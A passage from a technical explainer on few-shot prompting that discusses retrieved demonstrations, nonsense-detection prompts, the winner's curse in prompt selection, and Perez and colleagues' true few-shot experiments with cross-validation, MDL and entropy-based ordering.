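Liu and colleagues kept the wording fixed and chose new examples for every test question. They used a separate, smaller language model to turn each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then filled the prompt with the training questions whose vectors were closest to the test question's, along with their answers.

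In a trial on 100 questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten most similar training questions as demonstrations and 31% with the ten least similar. The full results below compare similar demonstrations with random ones. Scores are percentages except for ToTTo, where GPT-3 describes part of a table in a sentence and the score is BLEU.

| Dataset | Demonstrations in the prompt | Random | Similar | Labelled examples searched |
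|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.6 | 41.6 | 79,000 |
| WebQuestions | 64 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 3,400 |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 78,800 |
| ToTTo | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 120,000 |
| IMDB film reviews | 3 | 88.0 | 93.4 | 67,000 from SST-2 |

The column for similar demonstrations shows the best result from several methods of computing the vectors. The choice of method mattered most on TriviaQA, where one method scored 57.5%, lower than the score with random demonstrations.

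The order of similar demonstrations mattered little. Putting the most similar one last worked slightly better on Natural Questions, while putting it first worked slightly better on WebQuestions and TriviaQA.

Some of the improvement comes from helping the model identify the task. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 with random demonstrations answered the Library of Congress, apparently because it took "where" to mean a place. The similar demonstrations included a question about where the name "Jack Russell" came from, with a clergyman as the answer. With these, GPT-3 correctly answered Melvil Dewey.

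In other cases, the demonstrations contained the answer. One test question asks which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on, and a retrieved training question asks almost the same thing and gives the Persian style as the answer. For the question about which city Zeus was patron of, the expected answer is "Olympia", and one demonstration mentions the statue of Zeus at Olympia. Here GPT-3 was looking up a fact in the prompt, which is different from both locating a task and learning a new one.

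Copying from the nearest example doesn't explain the whole gain, however. When Liu and colleagues gave the answer of the most similar training question without using GPT-3, they got only 24.0% on Natural Questions. GPT-3 added less on the IMDB film reviews. After they fine-tuned the smaller model on SST-2, a vote among the labels of the most similar reviews got 92.5% without GPT-3, and adding GPT-3 raised this by only one point. GPT-3 with random demonstrations got 88.0%.

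Each prompt for Natural Questions contains 64 demonstrations, but the method needs the whole training set to choose from. Liu and colleagues tried smaller collections of 1,000 to 70,000 questions and found that accuracy rose with the size of the collection, while accuracy with random selection stayed about the same. Someone with only 64 labelled questions would have no others to choose from and should expect accuracy closer to 28.6%. It is fairer to compare the 41.6% with the scores of systems trained on the same questions. T5, a Google model that answers without looking up documents, got 34.5% after fine-tuning, and RAG, which does look them up, got 44.5%.

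Labelled data can also improve a prompt that contains no demonstrations. OpenAI's CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes, such as "a photo of a dog". Its developers reported that it matched ResNet-50, an established image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 had used. But Perez and colleagues noticed in the published code that the developers had used those same images to tune the descriptions and class names. The developers reported a gain of about 5 points from tuning the prompts alone.

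### What a failed prompt proves

These gains support a common complaint that low scores in early tests of GPT-3 may reflect bad prompts. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented extensively with the model in 2020, wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A bad answer shows only that the model didn't produce a good one with that prompt and those settings.

In terms of accuracy, if $a(P)$ is the model's long-run accuracy with prompt $P$, then its ability is at least

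$$\max_{P \,\in\, \text{prompts tried}} a(P),$$

and trying more prompts can only raise this lower bound. One of Gwern's examples is WiC, where Brown and colleagues had done no better than guessing. According to Gwern, better prompts raised accuracy to more than 70%. If so, the original score was a poor guide to what GPT-3 could do.

Repeated failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability, although the maxim, taken literally, would make this impossible to show because there is always another prompt to try. If each reasonable prompt had a one-in-five chance of working, twenty independent attempts would all fail only about 1% of the time. In practice, one person's prompts tend to resemble each other, so twenty failures from the same person are weaker evidence than twenty independent ones.

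Success also needs checking, because a prompt may contain the answer, as in the Zeus example, or may look good because someone tried many prompts on few questions. Even a real success with a carefully written prompt doesn't mean that ordinary users will get the same result.

### The "yo be real" prompt

In 2020, Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 gave serious answers to absurd questions. When asked how many eyes the sun has, for example, it answered one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was only continuing the conversation as the AI portrayed in it would, whether or not the answers were right. When he added two examples and an introduction saying that the AI was brilliant and would answer "yo be real" to nonsense, GPT-3 began to reject such questions.

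Cammarata said that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so the blogger Arram Sabeti ran a larger test, described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He started with a prompt of thirteen solved questions, five of them nonsense. GPT-3 recognised 14 of 15 new nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The one nonsense question it missed was about the volume of a square, which people also get wrong.

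Five of the seven false alarms were questions nobody could be expected to answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar. Other errors came from the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 at first rejected a question about how a hard drive works, and Sabeti noticed that both "How" examples were nonsense. He added two sensible "How" questions, tried again, and counted the new answer as correct in the final score.

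He then rewrote some of the nonsense examples as eight similar but sensible questions, separate from the 36. GPT-3 rejected six of them. It apparently rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" because a nonsense example had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii. GPT-3 had learned something about nonsense from the prompt, but also a few misleading word associations.

The dispute returned when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, described his own nonsense questions. When he and a colleague asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter took such answers as signs of "a mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the fluent prose. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, replied with a short version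 of the "yo be real" instruction and claimed that GPT-3 could then often tell sense from nonsense.

Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary from unusual questions. He also thought the instruction was ambiguous, because people might say "yo be real" to a sensible question that nobody could be expected to answer. So he added "I don't know" as a third option, gave one example of each kind of answer, tested the prompt on about two dozen new questions, and reported all of them.

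GPT-3 rejected some sensible but odd questions. It answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also answered "I don't know" to easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it gave an actual answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that it probably did better than chance at separating the three categories, but was not reliable.

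He also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. The questions that had received "yo be real" received it again, and those that had received "I don't know" now got wrong answers. Adding the "I don't know" option therefore didn't cause the false alarms, and it seems to have prevented some invented answers.

Readers of rictic's post got mixed results with their own questions. One found that GPT-3 rejected a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. Another blamed the sampling settings and kept the most probable of 20 generated answers to each question. GPT-3 then sensibly answered that there was no record of several obscure facts, but it rejected a question about whether ten elephants could fit in a Tesla, which it had answered correctly for the first reader.

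A further objection in the comments was that the instruction makes the task much easier by announcing that some questions will be nonsense. Suppose a model needs to be 80% sure before it rejects a question. The commenter guessed that its initial probability of nonsense might be one in 10,000 without the warning and one in three with it. In terms of odds, the wording of the question then has to supply evidence of

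$$\frac{0.8/0.2}{(1/3)/(2/3)} = 8 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.8/0.2}{(1/10{,}000)/(9{,}999/10{,}000)} \approx 40{,}000,$$

with the warning and without it. An unusual combination of words could easily make nonsense eight times more likely, but a factor of 40,000 would probably take some understanding of what the question means.

In Sabeti's results, GPT-3 caught 93% of the nonsense questions and wrongly rejected 19% of the sensible ones. If half of all questions were nonsense, about 83% of its rejections would be correct. If one in a hundred were nonsense, which is still more than most users would ask, only about 5% would be correct. The prompt revealed some ability to recognise nonsense that Hofstadter's questions had not, but using it for everyday questions would have made the model worse.

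## How choosing a prompt on labelled data raises a few-shot score

The best score among several prompts is partly luck, and scoring the winning prompt on a fresh test set removes that luck. But the winning prompt may really be better than the others, and a user with only four labelled examples might never have found it.

### Better prompts and luckier prompts

Suppose prompt $j$ has a long-run accuracy of $a_j$ but scores $\hat{a}_j$ on a particular labelled sample. If $w$ is the prompt with the highest score and $\bar{a}$ is the average long-run accuracy of all the prompts, then

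$$\hat{a}_w - \bar{a} = (a_w - \bar{a}) + (\hat{a}_w - a_w).$$

The term $a_w - \bar{a}$ is the real gain from choosing, and $\hat{a}_w - a_w$ is luck. Statisticians call this luck the winner's curse, because the chosen prompt tends to score lower on new data. It arises even though the model's weights never change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point for social scientists who use language models to label text. If they pick a prompt on one set of data, they need a separate set for the final score, even if the model was not trained on the first.

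Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give formulas for the average size of both parts, assuming that accuracies and errors follow bell curves. If the long-run accuracies of $m$ prompts have a standard deviation of $s$, and testing adds an independent error with a standard deviation of $e$, then

$$\text{real gain} = \kappa_m \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}, \qquad \text{luck} = \kappa_m \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

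where $\kappa_m$ is the average of the largest of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four prompts, 1.63 for twelve and 1.77 for sixteen.

The table applies these formulas to twelve prompts that are right about half the time. Their long-run accuracies typically differ from the average by 4 percentage points. Each prompt has its own labelled sample, and all gains are in percentage points.

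| Labelled examples per prompt | Real gain | Luck | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 35.9 | 37.0 |
| 120 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Unlimited | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

With five examples, a prompt can only score 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so the bell curve is a crude approximation, but the pattern is still informative. With 1,000 examples, luck adds almost nothing to the winning prompt's score, so the score is a good estimate of that prompt's accuracy. But the real gain from choosing is 6.1 points, compared with 1.1 with five examples. Although a large validation set makes the score more accurate for the chosen prompt, it therefore also makes it less representative of what a user with five examples could expect.

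Luck matters most when the prompts are equally good. With 120 examples per prompt and no real differences between prompts, luck would add 7.4 points instead of 5.6. Smith and Winkler (2007) describe the same pattern for business decisions in a correction to their paper "The Optimizer's Curse". The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options differ more, because the option with the highest true value then tends to be chosen.

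Both effects appear in Hu and Tang's experiments, in which Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed labelled set. One task was to sort questions into 50 types. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters chose rewrites using 16 labelled questions, its accuracy on 600 other questions rose by 13.7 points. With 256 labelled questions, it rose by 24.2 points. More labels led to a better instruction on this task, but the larger set made no clear difference on mathematics problems.

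The part of the score due to luck also shrank as the labelled set grew. Across four combinations of model and task, the final score on the labelled set exceeded accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Choosing once between prompts would usually produce a smaller gap, because here the models reused the same labelled set for up to 20 rounds of rewriting.

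### What a prompt can achieve and what a user can expect

The highest accuracy that any of the prompts can reach is $\max_j a_j$. Someone with a small set $D$ of labelled examples can't be sure of finding that prompt. If those examples lead to the choice of prompt $w(D)$, the accuracy to expect is

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[a_{w(D)}\big],$$

averaged over the examples that the user might happen to have. This is never higher than the maximum, and with few examples it may be close to the accuracy of a prompt chosen at random.

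Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, similarly distinguish which prompt looked best on a given sample from how well the whole procedure of choosing and then using a prompt would do on new data if repeated.

Which quantity matters depends on who will use the prompt. A company that picks one prompt using 10,000 labelled reviews and gives it to all its customers can fairly report that prompt's accuracy, since the customers will get the same accuracy. The same number would mislead a customer with a new task, five labelled examples and no tested prompt. A researcher asking whether a model can do a task at all wants the maximum, but should still score the best prompt on new examples so that luck in choosing it doesn't inflate the result.

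Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of scoring data matters, using prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. When the same questions were used to choose and score the best prompt, it scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Not all of this gap is luck, because the reference value is close to a plain average across prompts. It weights each prompt by the exponential of its accuracy, so a prompt with 34% accuracy gets only about 4% more weight than one with 30%.

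Another method in the same experiment measures luck better by repeatedly choosing a prompt on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those of the winning prompts chosen and scored on the same questions. Part of that difference could come from something other than luck, since choosing on half as many questions gives a slightly worse prompt. Luck was apparently a minor problem here, but the experiment had far more questions than a few-shot user has.

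### Three meanings of "few-shot"

Perez and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers were using the term "few-shot learning" for three different situations. A designer might, for instance, need a method to classify film reviews from four examples. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the designer also has labelled data from many other tasks, such as classifying product reviews or news topics, and can use it to train or adjust the method. In tuned few-shot learning, the designer has a large validation set of film reviews and uses it to choose the prompt or other settings. In true few-shot learning, the designer has neither and must use the four reviews both as demonstrations and to make every choice.

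In all three cases the aim is to find a method $\mathcal{A}$, including its prompt, with a low expected loss on new data,

$$\mathrm{EL}(\mathcal{A}, R) = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}, D_{\text{val}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(D_{\text{train}}, R); D_{\text{val}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{\text{train}}$ is the small set the method learns from, $D_{\text{val}}$ is a set of new examples, and $R$ covers random factors such as demonstration order. A designer with a large validation set can measure this loss for each candidate, but in true few-shot learning the designer must estimate it from $D_{\text{train}}$ alone.

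Perez and colleagues conclude that tuned few-shot learning should not count as few-shot learning. If a method uses 32 training examples and 1,000 validation examples, they would compare it with ordinary methods trained on all 1,032. This comparison seems right for someone deciding how to spend a labelling budget, but it is less relevant to someone who wants to know what a model can do without any change to its weights.

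They are also sceptical of papers that claim to have set everything by educated guess, because the methods are often so elaborate that it is hard to see how anyone could have designed them without checking results on labelled data. If the settings were chosen on other datasets, the method counts as multi-distribution few-shot learning, and its scores are not comparable with those of true few-shot learning.

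### Twelve prompts and five facts

To measure the difference, Perez and colleagues used 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth, from LAMA, a test of factual knowledge by Petroni and colleagues. They removed facts that are easy to guess from the name, such as which company created the Apple Watch. The model completes a sentence like "The birthplace of Dante was", and it scores a point if the correct answer is the most probable of about 20,000 candidate words.

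To test whether someone with only five known facts for a relation could pick a good wording, they collected up to 16 wordings for each relation, and 12 on average. One was a sentence by Petroni and colleagues. The others came from an existing collection, whose makers had paraphrased that sentence by translating it into another language and back. The makers had also extracted phrases from Wikipedia and paraphrased the most frequent ones.

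They tested nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. Four were GPT-3 models in OpenAI's paid service. The sizes of these four are again doubtful, except for the 175-billion-parameter model.

Since order can change accuracy so much, Perez and colleagues tried all $5! = 120$ orders of the five facts with every wording. After each order they added one new fact, giving 120 test questions per wording. They could also use the same 120 runs to compare the wordings on the five facts alone.

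### Cross-validation and description length

Cross-validation hides some of the labelled examples and tests how well the method predicts them from the rest. After a split of the data into $K$ parts, or folds, $F_1, \dots, F_K$, the score is the average loss

$$\mathrm{CV}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(F_{\neq k}); F_k\big),$$

where $F_{\neq k}$ contains every fold except $F_k$. With five facts and five folds, the model sees four facts as demonstrations and has to complete the fifth, and each fact takes a turn as the hidden one.

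With so few facts, counting right and wrong answers would produce many ties. Perez and colleagues therefore used the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing, while a very low probability costs a lot. Here is how this might work for two wordings, A and B:

| Hidden fact | Probability with A | Loss with A | Probability with B | Loss with B |
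|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Average | | 0.99 | | 1.28 |

Cross-validation picks A because its average loss is lower, although B gave the correct answer a higher probability for four of the five facts. If the user had drawn a different fifth fact, it would probably have picked B. The wording with the lowest loss also need not be the most accurate, because loss depends heavily on the worst cases, while accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability.

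The other method uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the idea that a good model allows a short description of the data. The method predicts each fold from the folds before it:

$$\mathrm{MDL}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{A}(F_{1:k-1}); F_k\big).$$

The model answers the first fact with no demonstrations, the next with one, and so on up to four. Suppose the probabilities of the correct answers are 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. The losses are 3.00, 1.61, 1.20, 0.92 and 0.69, with an average of 1.48. With logarithms to base 2, the losses add up to 10.7 bits, roughly the message length needed to send the five answers to someone who has the same model and the questions.

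MDL takes less compute, because a left-to-right model produces all five probabilities in one run, while cross-validation needs five runs. But MDL matches the task less closely. In the example, 40% of the total loss comes from the first fact, which the model answers without any demonstrations, although the finished prompt will always have five. Cross-validation tests every fact with four demonstrations, close to the number in actual use.

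### How much the choice helped

Perez and colleagues compared the chosen wordings with the average of all wordings, which is the expected score of a random choice, and with the most accurate wording on the 120 test questions. The wordings chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 points below the best. They usually beat the average, but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average and the best. Across the nine models, cross-validation closed about 30% of the gap and MDL about 25%, which is consistent with cross-validation being closer than MDL to how the prompt is actually used.

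For the 175-billion-parameter model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. The wording it chose beat the average only half the time, so its average gain must have come from a few large successes that outweighed the failures. About one time in twenty, the chosen wording scored about 40 points below the average.

Failures were less extreme on the smaller models. For most of them, cross-validation beat the average about 56% of the time and MDL about 55%. Across all nine models, there was a 27% chance of losing around 13 points. This is discouraging for anyone who would use such a method once, on one task, with no way of noticing that it had gone wrong.

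One possible remedy is to prefer a wording whose score depends less on the order of the facts. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for variation,

$$\mathrm{CV}_\alpha(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{R,F}[\mathrm{CV}] + \alpha\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_{R,F}[\mathrm{CV}]},$$

so that a larger $\alpha$ means a more cautious choice. With $\alpha = 2$, the choice beat the average 51% of the time instead of 50%. Three other criteria did no better than the original two. One of them looked at how probable the model found the whole sentence, including the question, instead of only the answer.

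More computation did not help either. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, results stopped improving after one run per wording for MDL and one run per fact for cross-validation, because the number of facts limited the results rather than the number of orders.

More surprisingly, when Perez and colleagues increased the number of labelled facts from 5 to 40 for the seven smaller models, the chosen prompt's accuracy did not consistently improve relative to the average and best prompts, nor was the chosen prompt consistently more likely to be the best one. In the calculation with twelve prompts whose accuracies typically differ from the average by 4 points, going from 5 to 40 labelled examples would raise the share of the possible gain achieved from 18% to 45%.

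However, the other facts also served as demonstrations, so the prompts became longer. With more demonstrations, the model may have relied less on the wording, which would make the differences between wordings smaller and harder to detect. If the typical difference fell from 4 points to 2, the calculated share with 40 examples would be only 25%. Repeating the experiment with 40 facts for choosing, but always five in the prompt, would test this explanation.

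Perez and colleagues also tried each model's best wording on the other models. The best wording for the model they label 13B closed 39% of the gap on the 175B model, more than the 24% closed by cross-validation on the 175B model itself with five facts. The best wordings for the smallest models hardly helped. Borrowing a wording still depends on labelled data, because someone has to use that data to find the best wording for a model of similar size.

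### Fewer and more natural prompts

Some phrases extracted from Wikipedia or translated back and forth are awkward, and a person would avoid them without any labelled data, so the average over all the wordings may be lower than what a sensible user would get. Perez and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, which used prompts that researchers had written by hand for three SuperGLUE tasks, with three prompts each for RTE and CB and four for WiC. One prompt for each task came from the GPT-3 paper, and the others came from earlier work by Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze.

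These prompts differ in layout and label words. For example, the CB prompt from the GPT-3 paper ends in "true", "false" or "neither", while the alternatives end in "yes", "no" or "maybe". The experimenters drew five training examples at random, making sure every class appeared, and measured accuracy on the full validation set. They repeated this with five different draws.

Cross-validation and MDL almost always chose a prompt with lower average accuracy than the best one, even though there were so few to choose from. Depending on the model, cross-validation beat the average 38% to 82% of the time on WiC and 1% to 83% of the time on CB. The 175B model had a 20% chance of losing 15 points on CB.

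Some of the three tasks are better evidence than others. On WiC, the average accuracies of the best and worst prompts were all between roughly 49% and 54%, so a better prompt could hardly raise the score, and most of the differences may be noise. On CB the differences are much larger, but the validation set has only 57 examples. If three prompts were equally accurate, at about 60%, the best score among them would still be up to 5.5 points too high on average.

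### Choosing settings for a fine-tuned model

A few-shot method has other settings besides the prompt. Perez and colleagues tested ADAPET, which had the best few-shot results on SuperGLUE in 2021. ADAPET fine-tunes ALBERT, a Google language model much smaller than GPT-3, on 32 labelled examples per task. This changes the model's weights, which prompting GPT-3 does not do. ADAPET trains ALBERT both to judge whether a label fits an input and to fill in hidden words.

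Its developers had used validation data to choose when to stop training and what fraction of the words to hide. Perez and colleagues took four options for each, or 16 combinations, and tried to choose between them using eight-fold cross-validation on only the 32 examples. They used the first prompt listed for each task, to avoid one that the developers had picked using validation data. The scores are averages over the eight SuperGLUE tasks and four different sets of 32 examples.

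| Settings for ADAPET | SuperGLUE validation score |
|---|---|
| Best of the 16 | 77.2 |
| Average of the 16 | 73.9 |
| Chosen by MDL | 73.4 |
| Chosen by cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Worst of the 16 | 69.4 |

Choosing with 32 examples was no better than picking settings at random, and scored about 4 points less than choosing with the validation labels. On individual tasks, the settings chosen by cross-validation were up to 8 points less accurate than the best settings, with the largest gap on RTE. On MultiRC, which asks questions about a passage, the settings chosen by MDL got 39.7% of questions completely right, compared with an average of 44.2% across settings and 38.5% for the worst.

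ADAPET's published score was 77.3, higher than those of two earlier methods by Schick and Schütze, PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8). With settings chosen using the 32 examples, ADAPET scored lower than both. Perez and colleagues give this as an example of how validation data can create a false appearance of progress.

The difference from iPET is fairly convincing, at almost 4 points. The difference from PET is only about one point, smaller than the standard deviation of 2.1 in ADAPET's score across the four training sets. Both comparisons also assume that the earlier methods had not benefited from validation data. Perez and colleagues doubted this for papers that claim to have used none. Schick and Schütze replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021), where they defended PET by testing it without a validation set.

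A preliminary test suggests that choosing these settings well takes far more than 32 examples. On WiC and MultiRC, cross-validation needed 2,000 to 3,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its choices were no better than average even with 9,000. A shortage of data can hardly be the main explanation at that size. After choosing the settings, Perez and colleagues trained a new model on all the examples. Fine-tuning the same model twice can give quite different results, so the settings may have been good even if the new model happened to turn out worse. For anyone with this much data, they suggest instead holding part of it back and keeping whichever trained model does best on that part.

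### How much of the gap could be luck

The best prompt is a less reliable comparison than the average prompt. In the LAMA experiment, the same 120 or so test questions were apparently used both to pick the best wording and to score it, since Perez and colleagues mention no second set. If so, the best wording was picked using the test answers, and its lead of 5 to 7 points over the chosen wordings would partly be luck.

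An accuracy measured on 120 questions has a standard error of up to 4.6 points. If twelve wordings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be 1.63 standard errors too high, or up to about 7.4 points, which is more than the reported difference. Averaging over 41 relations makes the result more precise but does not remove this overestimate, because the highest score is too high on average for every relation.

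The errors are probably not independent, however, because all the wordings for a relation may have faced the same questions. As Hu and Tang point out, the only questions that affect a comparison between two prompts are those that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If this happens for a fraction $q$ of $n$ questions, then with equally good prompts the luck of the best is about

$$\kappa_m \sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}.$$

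If answers were independent and 50% accurate, $q$ would be 0.5 and the gain from luck would be 7.4 points, as before. If two wordings typically differ on 20% of the questions, that gain falls to 4.7 points, and at 10% it falls to 3.3.

Real differences between the wordings reduce the part due to luck further. If the chosen wordings close 30% of the gap between the average and the best wording and still fall 6 points short of the best, then the best wording is 8.6 points above the average. If wordings differ on 10% to 20% of the questions, the formulas for real gain and luck give between 1.3 and 2.6 of those points as luck. This estimate is rough because Perez and colleagues do not report how often two wordings differed. It suggests that the best wording really was better than the average, by perhaps 6 or 7 points.

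Correcting for this would also make cross-validation look somewhat better than reported, since 2.6 points is about 40% of a true gap of 6 or 7 points, instead of the reported 30%. The figure of 21% for finding the best wording is also hard to interpret, because even someone who knew every wording's true accuracy would sometimes have chosen one that didn't get the highest test score.

Choosing a wording with five facts was only slightly better than choosing one at random. This central finding does not depend on the oracle, so it holds however good the best wording was. The five facts were not among the test questions, so luck did not inflate the chosen wordings' scores, and the average involves no choice.

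After finding the best of twelve wordings on 120 questions, the experimenters could have removed the luck from its score by testing it on 120 new ones. This would have added about 8% to the number of runs. Most LAMA relations probably had enough facts for this. In the tests on RTE, CB and WiC, the experimenters had already used the whole validation set for scoring, so they would have had to split it.

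### From LAMA to GPT-3's reported scores

Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated the few-shot ability of language models. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, estimated by how much in an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* (2021). Apparently working from the plotted results, Shah estimated that the best wording scores 5 to 6 points higher than a random one on LAMA. If a user can get 20% to 40% of that gain with five examples, typical few-shot results are 3 to 5 points too high.

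Shah's starting figure is smaller than the one the paper's text implies. If a wording closes 20% to 40% of the gap and is still 5 to 7 points below the best, the total gap is at least 6 points and more likely 8 or 9. Shah also subtracted nothing for luck, which has the opposite effect on his estimate. A reasonable estimate of the real advantage that labelled data gave on LAMA is 3 to 5 points.

Shah said the true figure could be higher, because researchers also use validation data to choose other settings and to design the method. ADAPET is the only direct evidence for this, and its loss of about 4 points came from only two settings. He also suspected that the same problem affects other fields in which researchers test a method where extra information is available. In his own work on imitation learning, which trains a system to copy demonstrated behaviour, progress was much slower when he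 did not let himself look at the final system's reward.

A few points can change which model scores higher. On LAMA, a model with the best wording often outscored a larger model with a wording chosen using five facts. But the demonstrations had a much larger effect. The 175B model's accuracy on LAMA rose from 22% with no demonstrations to 54% with five, and the 3 to 5 points gained by choosing the wording explain little of that increase.

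None of these experiments reran GPT-3's original benchmarks with choices made in a true few-shot way. The GPT-3 paper does not include LAMA, and Brown and colleagues mostly used labelled data to choose the number of demonstrations and a scoring rule, not to search through a dozen wordings. One therefore cannot correct their scores by subtracting 3 to 5 points. The correction could be close to zero for SuperGLUE, where they fixed the number of demonstrations at 32, unless they also tried several wordings. It should be larger for a paper that compared many prompts on a big validation set and reported the best one's score as a few-shot result.

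### What to report

Perez and colleagues ask researchers to list every prompt and setting they considered and explain how they chose among them. A reader can then see whether a result came from the only prompt tried or from the best of fifty.

They also want a method's example count to include any validation examples used to choose a prompt, a training objective or the form of the model. This count is right for comparing labelling costs, but it can mislead if the choice was only between two prompts, since 1,000 labels used that way contribute much less than 1,000 used for training.

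Once the method is final, the researcher should run it on the test set without checking it on the validation set first, and report the number of test runs, ideally one. Afterwards, the researcher can use the validation set to test which parts of the method matter. Perez and colleagues also want benchmark designers to release only a few labelled examples and keep the test sets private, so that nobody could break these rules by accident.

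Their last recommendation is to avoid copying settings from earlier papers that tuned them on the same benchmark, because the labelled data would still influence the result. This rule is the hardest to follow, because a researcher who has read that a certain prompt works well on CB cannot forget it, even if they choose the masking fraction again. True few-shot learning may no longer be strictly possible on a long-studied public benchmark, so a new task would give a cleaner test.

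## Getting good results without a validation set

With five labelled facts, Perez and colleagues could choose prompts only slightly better than a random pick. Lu and colleagues tried to rank prompts without further labels. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze instead fine-tuned models on several prompts and combined the models, so they didn't have to find the best prompt.

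### Ranking orders by entropy

Lu and colleagues put four labelled reviews in all 24 possible orders, making 24 prompts. The language model continues each prompt with a new review and a label. The researchers sample at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, so that the new reviews vary. One generated product review begins "It works just the same, i just prefer my iPhone 6". Because the generated labels may be wrong, the researchers discard them and keep only the texts, which form an unlabelled "probing set" used in place of a validation set.

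The model then classifies the whole probing set $D$ once with each order. If $p_m^v$ is the share of texts that get label $v$ with order $m$, the global entropy of that order is

$$\mathrm{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_{v} p_m^v \log p_m^v.$$

An order scores high if the model assigns the labels evenly. Suppose the probing set has ten reviews, and one order makes the model label nine of them Positive and one Negative. Its global entropy is $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.33$ nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. An order with a 6-to-4 split ranks higher because its entropy is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split.

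Local entropy uses the probabilities behind each prediction. If $p_{i,m}^v$ is the probability of label $v$ for text $i$, then

$$\mathrm{LocalE}_m = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p_{i,m}^v \log p_{i,m}^v,$$

which is high when the model is unsure about individual texts. The reasoning is that a model with great confidence in every answer is probably not telling the classes apart well. With either measure, Lu and colleagues keep the four highest-ranked orders and report their average score.

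Global entropy raised scores by an average of 13% over eleven classification datasets and six models, and local entropy raised them by 9.6%. These are relative gains, so 13% would take an accuracy of 60% to about 68%. The table averages the eleven datasets separately for each model to show how the gains differ between models. The oracle in the last column picks the four best orders using the validation labels.

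| Model | All orders | Chosen by global entropy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 51.9 | 56.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 50.7 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 57.5 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 61.8 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 62.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 80.6 | 81.7 | 84.2 |

The largest GPT-3 gained only about one point on average, mostly from Subj and CB. Its accuracy on CB rose from 75.1% to 79.9%, compared with 83.0% for the oracle. But CB's validation set is so small that this gain amounts to fewer than three questions, and it comes from just two sets of demonstrations.

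Global entropy lowered the score in only three of the 66 combinations of model and dataset. It also made some results much steadier. On SST-2, the 2.7B model's average rose by only 2.2 points, but the standard deviation fell from 10.7 to 4.2.

Lu and colleagues also tried splitting the four labelled reviews in half and using one half as a validation set. Over the four sizes of GPT-2, average accuracy on SST-2 was 65.3% with all orders, 68.4% with the split, 74.6% with local entropy and 77.3% with global entropy. The split is a weak baseline because a prompt can get only none, one or both of the two validation reviews right, so many prompts tie. Lu and colleagues did not test cross-validation with probabilities, which would have used all four reviews and avoided most ties.

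### What entropy cannot detect

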